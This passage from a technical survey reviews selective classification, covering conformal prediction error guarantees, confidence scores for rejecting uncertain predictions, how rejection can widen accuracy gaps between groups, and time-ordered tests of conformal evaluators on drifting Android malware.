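With fewer than 461 examples, the correction exceeds 5% and no level works. The square-root formula is loose for small error rates, and an exact binomial calculation, like the Clopper–Pearson bound, would allow an observed error rate of about 4.1% with 1,000 examples.

The limit on selective risk is then (ε − P(empty)) / P(single), where P(empty) and P(single) are the frequencies of empty and single-label sets at the stricter level ε′. The published formula has ε′ in the numerator, but the derivation supports only ε. For example, let ε be 5% and ε′ be 1.6%. If the predictor run at ε′ gives no empty sets and 40% single-label sets, the published formula limits selective risk to 4.0%, but the correct limit is 12.5%.

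The paper corrects earlier work. Linusson et al. (2016) and Bortolussi et al. (2019) applied the online formula to fixed calibration sets without adjusting it, which is approximately right only when the calibration set is large. Other researchers used different formulas.

### Why an ICE has no such guarantee

An ICE uses conformal p-values but not the conformal rule. It compares only the predicted class's p-value with thresholds tuned for F1 rather than for an error rate.

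On exchangeable data, a p-value threshold for malware limits how often the evaluator rejects correct malware predictions. With a threshold of 0.25, at most about a quarter of malicious files will have a malware p-value too low to pass. The threshold does not limit how many harmless files have a malware p-value high enough to pass, and these files become accepted mistakes when the classifier labels them malware.

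Suppose half of all files are malicious and a useless classifier gives each file a random malware probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It predicts malware when the probability is above 0.5 and benign otherwise, so the predicted label's p-value is also above 0.5. An ICE with thresholds of 0.10 accepts every prediction, and half of them are wrong. A conformal predictor with ε at 10% gives 80% of the files both labels and rejects them. Half of its single-label sets are also wrong, but its developer can calculate this from the formula by dividing ε by the 20% of files that get a single label. The ICE's developer would have to notice the problem from the calibration labels.

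The ICE was also designed for drifting malware, where exchangeability fails and no conformal error rate would hold anyway. Barbero and colleagues give this as a reason to separate the classifier's prediction from the decision to reject. They report that a rejection method based directly on conformal prediction did poorly on their drifting data.

### What low credibility shows

Barbero and colleagues explain the ICE's success with an argument about empty prediction sets. In conformal prediction, credibility is the smallest ε at which the prediction set becomes empty. They say low credibility means a relatively high probability that the true label is in the empty set. That is impossible if every case belongs to a known class, so they interpret this probability as the probability that the case has drifted.

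A file can get an empty prediction set even when it belongs to one of the known classes. A conformal predictor is allowed to be wrong with probability ε, and an empty set is one kind of error. Under exchangeability, about 5% of ordinary files have a p-value of 0.05 or less for their true class, so at ε = 0.05 their prediction sets leave that class out.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 files have drifted, and 60 of those have credibility below 0.05. If the classifier labels the other 9,900 files correctly, about 495 of them will also have credibility that low. Only 60 of the 555 low-credibility files, or 11%, have drifted. Low credibility is useful evidence, since it raises the probability of drift from 1% to 11%. But that probability depends on how common drift is and how strange the drifted files look, and a p-value alone doesn't measure either.

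High credibility doesn't rule out drift either, since a new malware family with the same features as benign apps will have ordinary benign p-values.

Many low p-values together are more informative than one alone. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 new files, chance alone would rarely give many more than 70 files a largest p-value of 0.05 or less. If 120 files had p-values that low, the team could be fairly sure the data had changed, but it wouldn't know which of the 120 had drifted or how many drifted files had passed as ordinary.

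### Guarantees for the accepted cases

Choosing which cases to accept can break exchangeability. Suppose a service sets its acceptance threshold at the confidence score of the 700th most confident of 1,000 calibration examples. Exactly 700 calibration examples pass, one of them at the threshold, whereas a new case can pass with any score above it, so the accepted calibration examples and the accepted new case are no longer exchangeable.

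*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) fixes this by ranking the new case together with the calibration examples and accepting the top 701 of the 1,001. The selection doesn't depend on which case is new, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable. The method then computes prediction sets from only the accepted calibration examples, and the error rate of these sets is at most the chosen limit on average. The service has to recompute the threshold for every new case. A second version computes both thresholds once, but it needs independent examples from a single distribution, and its guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ.

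Accepted cases can still get several labels. Xu and colleagues tested the second version on small photographs of ten kinds of object, accepting 70% of them with a 10% error limit. The error rate was just under 10%, but the average set contained about 2.5 labels. On retinal photographs with five grades of disease, using a loss that accounts for the order of the grades, the average set contained about 2.6 grades. A hospital that wanted a single grade would still have to send many of the accepted cases to a doctor. The guarantee does not cover rejected cases.

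The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as prediction sets grow. A classifier that gives one label per case can't reduce its errors by adding labels. The only option is to raise the confidence threshold, which may increase or decrease selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* handles this case for exchangeable data by measuring how stable the chosen threshold is. If leaving out one calibration example barely moves the threshold, the rule should perform nearly as well on a new case as on the calibration data. The threshold is less stable when the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds.

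For a target error rate α, the method guarantees on average that

accuracy of accepted predictions ≥ 1 − α − β / (share accepted)

where β measures the instability. The published formula omits the division by the share accepted, but the derivation needs it. If β is 0.006 and the classifier accepts 60% of cases, the possible shortfall is one percentage point. That was the estimated β in a test with 1,000 calibration photographs and a 90% accuracy target. Accuracy came out slightly below 90% without a correction for β and slightly above with one. The estimate comes from repeatedly resampling the calibration data, and nobody has yet proved that this gives a valid β.

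A low error rate is not much use if the classifier rejects almost everything. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) test a fixed list of thresholds and jointly certify a maximum selective risk, a minimum share of cases accepted, and a lower limit on the value of the accepted predictions minus a penalty for abstaining. The certificate requires independent examples and separate datasets for training, choosing the candidate thresholds and certification.

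The procedure also needs many certification examples. With 35 candidate settings and δ at 5%, it takes about 32,000 to guarantee that the classifier accepts at least 1% of cases. Guaranteeing at least 50% takes about 640, although passing the error test may take more. If no setting passes, the procedure returns "infeasible". In one set of 480 simulated runs, it did so 330 times, and the 150 certificates it issued all held on test data. Yu and Liu do not claim that the certificate still holds if the data changes.

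### Conformal methods for shifting data

Weighting the calibration examples can correct some shifts. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each example a weight equal to the probability of its features in the new data divided by their probability in the old. If PDFs were 10% of the calibration files and are now 50% of incoming files, each PDF counts as 5 and each non-PDF as 0.56. The p-value is then the weight of the files at least as strange as the new one divided by the weight of all the files, with the new file included in both totals.

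The weights give a few examples most of the influence. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes the error rate more variable. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the PDF example, 1,000 calibration files have an effective sample size of only about 360.

Weighting also depends on several assumptions that malware tends to break:

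- The relation between features and labels must stay the same. A malicious family that looks benign changes it.
- The old data must have been able to produce every kind of new input, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. If a new kind of file had no chance of appearing before, no finite weight can make up for its absence.
- The new distribution must not depend on the training data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. Malware writers who test their programs against the detector make it depend on them.
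- Someone has to know the weights or estimate them from unlabelled files, and bad estimates weaken the guarantee.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes other methods for label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of files within each class does not. P-values computed separately for each class stay valid under label shift without weights. The ordinary conformal guarantee also does not cover inputs that an opponent chooses to mislead the classifier.

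Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the data by adjusting ε after every case:

new ε = old ε + γ × (target error rate − error)

Here the error is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a 5% target and γ at 0.01, each mistake lowers ε by 0.0095 and each correct set raises it by 0.0005. Lowering ε makes later sets larger. Since ε can't drift far outside 0 to 1, the decreases and increases must nearly cancel, which requires about one mistake per 20 cases. If ε starts at 5%, the error rate over 10,000 cases will be within one percentage point of the target, no matter how the data change.

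The guarantee is a long-run average, so a week with many mistakes can be offset by a later one with few. It also applies to all the sets together, so the single-label sets can have a higher error rate. The method needs the true label of every case, which is a harder requirement for a review service. If the service reviews only rejected files, it never learns whether the predictions it accepted were right.

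## Experiments on fixed test sets

Most research on rejection uses the same basic experiment. Researchers train a classifier, run it on a held-out test set, and rank its predictions by confidence score. They then remove the least confident predictions and count the mistakes among the rest. Because they know every true label, they can repeat this at every threshold or compare several confidence scores on the same predictions.

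An experiment on a fixed test set measures how well a confidence score separates a model's mistakes from its correct predictions when new cases resemble old ones. It usually can't show whether the score will still work next year, because the training and test examples come from the same collection. It also leaves out the human reviewers, who might make some of the same mistakes as the model on the cases it rejects.

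### Early results

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) did much to popularize the usual baseline, the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a correct prediction ranks above an incorrect one, which happens 50% of the time in a random ranking.

| Test set | Error rate | Average top probability on mistakes | Correct prediction ranked above mistake |
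|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |

The softmax outputs were misleading as probabilities but useful for ranking predictions. The digit network assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong predictions and 91% to its predictions on random noise, but most of its correct predictions scored higher than both averages.

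Even a good ranking sends many correct predictions to review, because mistakes are rare. On CIFAR-10, the average precision for finding mistakes was 43%, compared with 5% for flagging at random. This means that 43% of the flagged photographs were misclassified, averaged over thresholds that catch from a few mistakes to all of them.

The same score often picked out unfamiliar inputs, but it had trouble when they differed only subtly from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then gave it words from tweets and blogs. A newspaper word scored higher than a word from a tweet 80% of the time, but higher than a word from a blog, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, only 61% of the time.

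Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their guaranteed-error procedure to larger image classifiers in 2017, allowing a 0.1% chance of missing each error target. ImageNet, the hardest of their datasets, contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of test images the classifiers could accept.

| Task | Target error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 45% |
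| ImageNet, true class among the top five guesses | 2% | 59% |
| ImageNet, top guess only | 5% | 49% |
| ImageNet, top guess only | 2% | 26% |

The error rate on the reserved test images stayed within the target in all 38 reported combinations of network, task and target, although those images came from the same pool as the ones used to set the threshold.

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of all images but only 0.9% of those it accepted. Someone reviewing the other 21% would therefore see nearly nine in ten of the network's mistakes, and about one in four of the images they reviewed would be misclassified. On ImageNet, a service would have to review three-quarters of the photographs to reach a 2% error rate on the top guess.

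Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, measuring uncertainty by the variation between runs. It matched softmax on the two CIFAR datasets but did much worse on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, more than 20% of the accepted predictions were wrong, compared with 10% for softmax.

### Comparisons across many classifiers

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, ranked the ImageNet predictions of 523 publicly available networks, mainly by maximum softmax probability. The best network, a vision transformer, was 95% accurate at 80% coverage and 99% accurate at 47% coverage, so a service that needed 99% accuracy would still have to review more than half of its images.

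Overall accuracy was a poor guide to these results. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network, had higher accuracy at full coverage and a better AURC than a small vision transformer. But it never got above 95% accuracy, however many predictions it rejected, because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. The small transformer stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who ignores every model B prediction with a confidence of 0.4 will never lose money, whereas rejection can't improve model A.

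Nobody has fully explained why some transformers rank their predictions so well. Several did better than a larger transformer trained on four billion images to estimate uncertainty, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. Other transformers with similar designs did much worse. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, was the most reliable way to improve the ranking. It nearly always helped, even when the imitated network ranked its own predictions worse.

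Monte Carlo dropout again did worse than softmax at finding mistakes, although the same team found in a companion study that dropout detected images from unknown classes well. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on which failures a test includes. Jaeger and colleagues criticise earlier research for this. They describe four separate fields working on failure detection, each with its own measures and baselines, and object to tests in which every failure comes from a change that alters the correct label, because a classifier can also fail when only the appearance of the image changes. Rabanser and Papernot chose the maximum softmax probability as their baseline because Jaeger and colleagues had found it hard to beat in a large comparison.

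### Repairing a weak softmax score

Some classifiers rank their predictions badly because of how they turn logits into a confidence score, and developers can fix this without retraining. Cattelan and Silva tested such fixes on 84 ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. Dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score removed most of the unusually bad rankings. After this change, a network's accuracy largely determined how well it did with rejection, which suggests that much of the earlier variation between networks came from how confidence was scored.

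Temperature scaling has given less consistent results. Galil and colleagues found that it improved the ranking for most of their networks. Rabanser and Papernot found, in experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, that it corrected the probabilities but barely changed the gap between the actual ranking and a perfect one.

Differences between the networks may explain this. In the larger study, the networks that benefited tended to have a best-fitting temperature below one, and those with a temperature above one tended to get worse. Lower temperatures give more weight to the gap between the two largest logits, so they should help if that gap is a better score than the softmax probability.

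*Know When to Abstain* gives direct evidence that the gap is better, at least for images. The table shows the normalised AURC (0 for a perfect ranking, 1 for a random one) for two image classifiers on ImageNet and a small language model, DistilBERT, on Amazon customer reviews.

| Confidence score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.542 | 0.256 | 0.368 |
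| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.376 |
| Energy | 0.901 | 0.590 | 0.397 |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.686 |
| Distance to correctly classified examples compared with misclassified ones | 0.230 | 0.187 | 0.374 |
| That comparison combined with the logit gap | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.358 |

On images, subtracting the second-largest logit from the largest gave about 83% of the improvement from softmax to the best score in the table for CLIP, and about 98% for EVA. On the reviews, it did slightly worse than softmax.

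The CLIP comparison may overstate how much the alternatives improve on softmax. CLIP's softmax score did no better than its largest raw logit, which also scored 0.542. This might mean that the softmax ran at a high temperature, where its score depends little on the second-largest logit. For EVA, whose softmax baseline was much stronger, the improvement was smaller but still substantial.

Two scores intended to detect unfamiliar inputs, energy and the plain distance to nearby training examples, were worse than softmax at finding mistakes in all three columns. On average across ImageNet and six of its variants, energy ranked CLIP's predictions worse than chance, with a normalised AURC of 1.15. Energy might work better as an adjustment to another score, which is how Akhavan Attar and colleagues used it.

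### Trained rejection, ensembles and distances

The distance comparison in the table does well because it looks for mistakes directly. It approximates a ratio that is the best possible score under a classical statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma:

score = (density of such inputs among correct predictions) / (density of such inputs among mistakes)

Here, density means how common inputs like the new one are within each group. These densities are unknown, so the method estimates the logarithm of the ratio from distances between hidden-layer values. If the nearest correctly classified training examples are 2 away from a new photograph and the nearest misclassified ones are 6 away, the score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. If the distances were swapped, the score would be about −1.1. A plain distance score would show only that the photograph was near some training example.

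The method needs misclassified training examples for comparison. A network that has memorised its training set has hardly any, so its developer would need to collect mistakes from other labelled data. The benefit in the ImageNet test also depended on the number of labelled images. With 0.1% of them, roughly one per class, the combined score for CLIP was 0.245, almost the same as the logit gap alone. With 10% it improved to 0.200, close to the 0.187 it reached with all of them.

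The logit gap and the combined score still outperformed softmax when the tests mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches or digitally corrupted images. For EVA on the mixture with sketches, softmax scored 0.319, the logit gap 0.197 and the combined score 0.182. A more accurate classifier also helped. With the best score for each classifier, the average AURC over ImageNet and three variants was 0.039 for EVA and 0.064 for CLIP. The paper's text gives 0.050 for CLIP, but that average includes three more datasets on which EVA was not tested.

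Some methods instead train the network to reject. Self-adaptive training starts with ordinary training, then gradually revises the labels of uncertain examples using the network's own predictions, and adds an "abstain" class. Rabanser and Papernot compared it with softmax and with ensembles of five networks, repeating each test five times. Self-adaptive training slightly narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking, and ensembles narrowed it most.

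Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) also favoured ensembles in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, an earlier comparison of eight methods on ImageNet-scale data. They found that ordinary ensembles and MIMO, a single network that produces several predictions at once, gave the best uncertainty estimates for both known and unknown classes. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, while the logit gap takes almost none.

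To see how much useful information softmax missed, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained little over the classifier's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it gained much more over softmax, with or without temperature scaling, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photographs, it gained little only over the ensemble. The harder tasks seem to leave more room for better scores. However, the gains are measured in squared prediction error, so the second network can also gain by correcting overconfidence without improving the ranking.

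With any of these methods, the ranking can still get worse when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, and found that the stronger the corruption, the further accuracy fell below that of a perfect ranking. They saw the same problem in a cancer-detection task when the test images came from a hospital not included in the training data. Such tests compare two fixed datasets, so they measure the effect of a single change but not of continual drift.

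### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier by choosing among fixed answers. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. They used the softmax probability of the first answer token as the confidence score.

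| Model and test | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC divided by that of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model made fewer mistakes but was no better at ranking its answers by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot conclude from the fall in E-AURC that a larger model narrows the gap, but E-AURC depends on accuracy. The last column, calculated from their figures, corrects for this.

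The softmax score was least useful on the most doubtful questions. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions with the clearest answers and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Random ranking on a large test set gives an E-AURC of at most about 0.37, whatever the accuracy, so the model's E-AURC on the noisiest questions was at least 86% of what random ranking would give. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved the ranking on both tests, but temperature scaling did not.

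Confidence can also come from a separate model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) asked six language models to break scientific claims and questions into simple conditions. A smaller model then compared each condition with sentences from the evidence and estimated the probability that they supported it and the probability that they contradicted it. The confidence score was the largest difference between these two probabilities across the essential conditions.

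Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention greatly reduces errors, often halving them. Their figures for PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, don't support that conclusion at the coverages that the operator of a service would probably want.

| Language model | Error rate at full coverage | Error rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% |
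| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% |

Rejecting the least confident fifth of the answers made the error rate slightly higher in all six results. These results aren't independent, because the same smaller model supplied every confidence score. The average error rate over all coverage levels was lower than the error rate with no rejection, so rejection probably helped when the system rejected many more answers.

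One weakness of the score is that it uses only the most clear-cut condition. Suppose a claim has two essential conditions, and the evidence plainly supports one but contains almost nothing about the other. The system's confidence will be high even though the verdict depends on the doubtful condition.

Error rates on the second dataset, SciFact, fell from about 60% at full coverage to about 51% at 80%, but this test can't show whether the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones on ordinary claims. The published results only make sense if every claim tested had the same correct label, "not enough information". A version of the system that always gave this answer was 100% accurate, and a version that always had to give a definite verdict was 0% accurate. The full system was about 40% accurate and had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three possible labels) of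 0.19, which is the value expected at that accuracy if only one label ever occurs.

In these experiments, no score beat softmax by a wide margin on both images and text. The combined score was better than softmax on every dataset in the table above, but on the reviews it only reduced the normalised AURC from 0.368 to 0.358. A version using Mahalanobis distance and the softmax probability reached 0.354. The logit gap may have helped less there partly because the lower-ranked classes carry less additional information when there are few possible labels.

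### When rejection widens gaps between groups

Rejection can improve average accuracy while making predictions less reliable for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed.

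Suppose that such a classifier examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have fluid but no tube.

| | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 15 | 600 | 615 |
| Confident and wrong | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Unsure and right | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Unsure and wrong | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 45% | 89% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after rejecting unsure predictions | 37.5% | 97% | 93% |

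Rejecting low-confidence predictions raises average accuracy from 84.5% to 93%, but lowers accuracy for patients with fluid and no tube from 45% to 37.5%. When the missing tube dominates the classifier's decision, it predicts no fluid with high confidence. If the fluid is visible enough to outweigh the missing tube, the prediction is correct, but the conflicting clues lower its confidence. Rejection therefore removes a larger share of the correct predictions for this group than of the mistakes.

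Jones and colleagues explain the effect using the margin, which is the confidence score when a prediction is correct and the negative of that score when it is wrong. Rejection removes the cases with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve, raising the threshold always improves accuracy when the curve is centred above zero, meaning the classifier is right on more than half of the group, and always reduces accuracy when the centre is below zero. They prove this for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve.

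In their experiments, average accuracy rose with rejection on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy varied:

- In a task on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, this group's accuracy fell as the classifier rejected more.
- In three other tasks, including the chest X-rays, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to 50%, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

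Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to softmax.

To check whether rejection itself was unfair to the weakest group, Jones and colleagues compared it with an imaginary rule that accepts the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions overall but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the X-ray example, this rule would accept 615 of the 845 correct predictions and 45 of the 155 mistakes. For patients with fluid but no tube, it would accept about 33 correct predictions and 16 mistakes on average, an accuracy of 67% instead of 37.5%. On their datasets, real rejection did substantially worse than the imaginary rule for the weakest group. They also prove that real rejection can never do better than the imaginary rule for that group when the two groups' margins form bell curves that differ only in their centres.

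Using a separate threshold for each class, as an ICE does, would not solve the problem, because all the missed patients in the example are predicted to have "no fluid" and so share a threshold with the healthy patients. A hospital could set a separate threshold for patients without tubes, but most of these patients may be healthy too, and the hospital can't identify the ones with fluid without already knowing the correct diagnosis.

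Jones and colleagues tested whether it helps to make the classifier perform more equally across groups before it rejects anything. They used group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to reduce its loss on whichever group is currently doing worst, instead of its average loss. With this training, accuracy for the weakest group consistently improved as the classifier rejected more, at a rate close to that of the imaginary rule. Small gaps remained on the chest X-rays and on a dataset of bird photographs. The method needs to know each training example's group, so it can't be used directly when nobody has recorded the groups or recognised the shortcut. They measured only accuracy, and left open how to weigh the drawbacks of abstaining or the fairness of rejecting one group more often than another.

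## Malware tests by the developers of conformal evaluation

Most of the experiments so far used test data that closely resembled the training data. Malware changes over time, so the developers of conformal evaluation tested their method on files newer than the classifier's training files. Rejection greatly raised the F1 score of the accepted predictions, but that score doesn't show how many correct predictions went to reviewers.

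### Replaying malware in time order

Cross-validation, a common way to test a classifier, shuffles the examples and splits them into, say, ten parts. Each part serves once as the test set for a classifier trained on the other nine. With malware, shuffling means that the classifier trains on files newer than some of those it is tested on. Malicious programs come in families of close relatives, and a training set drawn from the whole period probably includes a relative of almost every test file, whereas a scanner in use can't have trained on families that don't exist yet.

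Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on Drebin, the SVM-based Android detector. Its F1 score was 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation, but only 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Benign and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use a recently added Android function.
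- The share of malware in the test data must be realistic, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The last rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is in the test data. A version of Drebin trained on 90% malware had an F1 of 0.45 on test data with 10% malware and 0.94 on test data with 90%. Removing benign apps from a test raises F1 because it leaves fewer apps to flag by mistake, even though the detector finds no more malware.

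A time-ordered test replays the past. Researchers train and calibrate on the oldest data, freeze the classifier and its thresholds, and then feed in the newer apps one month at a time, using the true labels only to score the results. To summarise *N* monthly scores *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>N</sub>, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ<sub>k=1…N−1</sub> (*F*<sub>k</sub> + *F*<sub>k+1</sub>) / 2

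Monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6. The first and last months have half weight and all other months count equally, however few apps a month contains.

In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the same study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following 48 months. Its AUT was 0.50, compared with an F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation. They excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 9% of the source collection. A real service would have to classify those apps too, and they may be the ones that most need human review.

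### The 2017 tests

Jordaney and colleagues created drift by combining two collections of Android apps. They trained Drebin on its original dataset of 123,435 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, then tested it on 9,000 apps from Marvin, a collection that extends to 2014. Half of the test apps were malicious. They chose thresholds that maximised F1 on the calibration data, requiring an F1 of at least 0.99 and acceptance of at least 76% of predictions. The results are from their paper, except for the last column, which is calculated from them by subtraction.

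| | All predictions | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign apps labelled benign | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Benign apps labelled malicious | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious apps labelled malicious | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malicious apps labelled benign | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |

Selective risk fell from 32% to 8% at 71% coverage. Recall rose from 36% to 76%, and F1 from 0.53 to 0.86, only because 2,386 missed malicious apps were set aside for review.

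About 91% of the rejected predictions were mistakes, so few reviews would have been wasted. But malware is much rarer in practice than in this test. If only 10% of the apps had been malicious, and the evaluator had still rejected the same proportions of benign and malicious apps, about 52% of the rejected predictions would have been mistakes.

Jordaney's group then added the rejected apps, with their correct labels, to the training data. On another 9,000 Marvin apps, the retrained detector caught 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign apps. The group doesn't compare this with retraining on 2,627 randomly chosen Marvin apps, so the improvement may have come from having recent examples of any kind.

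The Windows task was to assign malware to its family. Jordaney and colleagues trained a classifier on seven families and tested it on an eighth, Tracur, so every answer was bound to be wrong. It labelled 358 of 509 Tracur files as Vundo and most of the others as a version of Kelihos. The Tracur files had p-values close to zero for all seven known families, while some of their probabilities were above 0.5. But the p-values were computed from those same probabilities, so a strict enough probability threshold for each family could have rejected the same files. The researchers report no error or rejection rates for this task.

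Barbero and colleagues, who include one member of the original team, later objected that joining two datasets had made drift artificially easy to detect. They compared feature frequencies in the training and test malware using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The divergence was 696.66 for the joined datasets, but averaged 189.55 between the training data and each test period for apps sampled from a single source over five years. The Windows test has a similar weakness, since the absence of a whole family is a more abrupt change than gradual drift.

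### Five years of Android apps

For their own experiment, Barbero and colleagues took 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps dated January 2014 to December 2018 from AndroZoo, a large public archive. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on the following 48 months without retraining. The classifier was again Drebin, and the search maximised F1 while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration predictions. The table shows the AUT of the F1 score.

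| | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility thresholds** | | | |
| No rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted predictions | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Rejected predictions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| **Credibility and conformal confidence** | | | |
| Accepted predictions | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| **Probability thresholds** | | | |
| No rejection | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
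| Accepted predictions | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected predictions | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

With credibility thresholds, the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators kept F1 above 0.8 on accepted predictions for two years. Barbero's group says this doubled the model's useful life. They also say that without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in under a year. If they mean that its F1 fell below 0.5, that can't be right, because labelling apps by coin flip gives an F1 of only about 0.17 when 10% of them are malware.

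Rejection rates started near the 15% limit and rose each year, to an average of 26.45 apps a day, or roughly 19% of the dataset's daily average of about 142. As the detector's F1 fell, the evaluators rejected a growing share of malicious apps but a fairly stable share of benign ones. Barbero and colleagues take this as evidence that changes in malware caused most of the decline.

The table doesn't give the rejection rate behind each average, which makes the evaluators hard to compare, because an evaluator can raise its F1 by rejecting more apps. The cross-conformal evaluator rejects more apps when more of its ten classifiers have to agree before it accepts a prediction, and it eventually rejected everything when all ten had to agree. Its lead over the inductive evaluator could therefore come from a better ranking, more rejections or both. The same uncertainty applies to the inductive evaluator's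 improvement from 0.762 to 0.887 when the researchers added thresholds on conformal confidence.

The researchers also calibrated the inductive evaluator to reject as little as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more. Rejections then stayed below 10% for all 48 months, but the F1 of accepted predictions fell as the malware changed. A team can use a threshold chosen in 2014 to limit either its reviewers' workload or its detector's decline, but not both.

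### What an F1 score of zero means

The classifier's F1 was zero in every test month on the predictions that the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators rejected. Barbero and colleagues conclude from this that the classifier was wrong about every rejected app. That doesn't follow, because F1 doesn't count true negatives, which here are benign apps that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose an evaluator rejects 100 apps that the classifier labelled benign, and 90 of them are benign. There are no true positives and 10 false negatives, so F1 is zero although 90% of the predictions were right.

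Elsewhere, the researchers draw a narrower conclusion, that all the rejected *malware* would have evaded the classifier. This one is sound because the rejected predictions included no true positives, so the classifier must have labeled every malicious app among them benign. Reviewers would not have wasted time on malware that the classifier had already caught, but they could still have spent most of their time on harmless apps.

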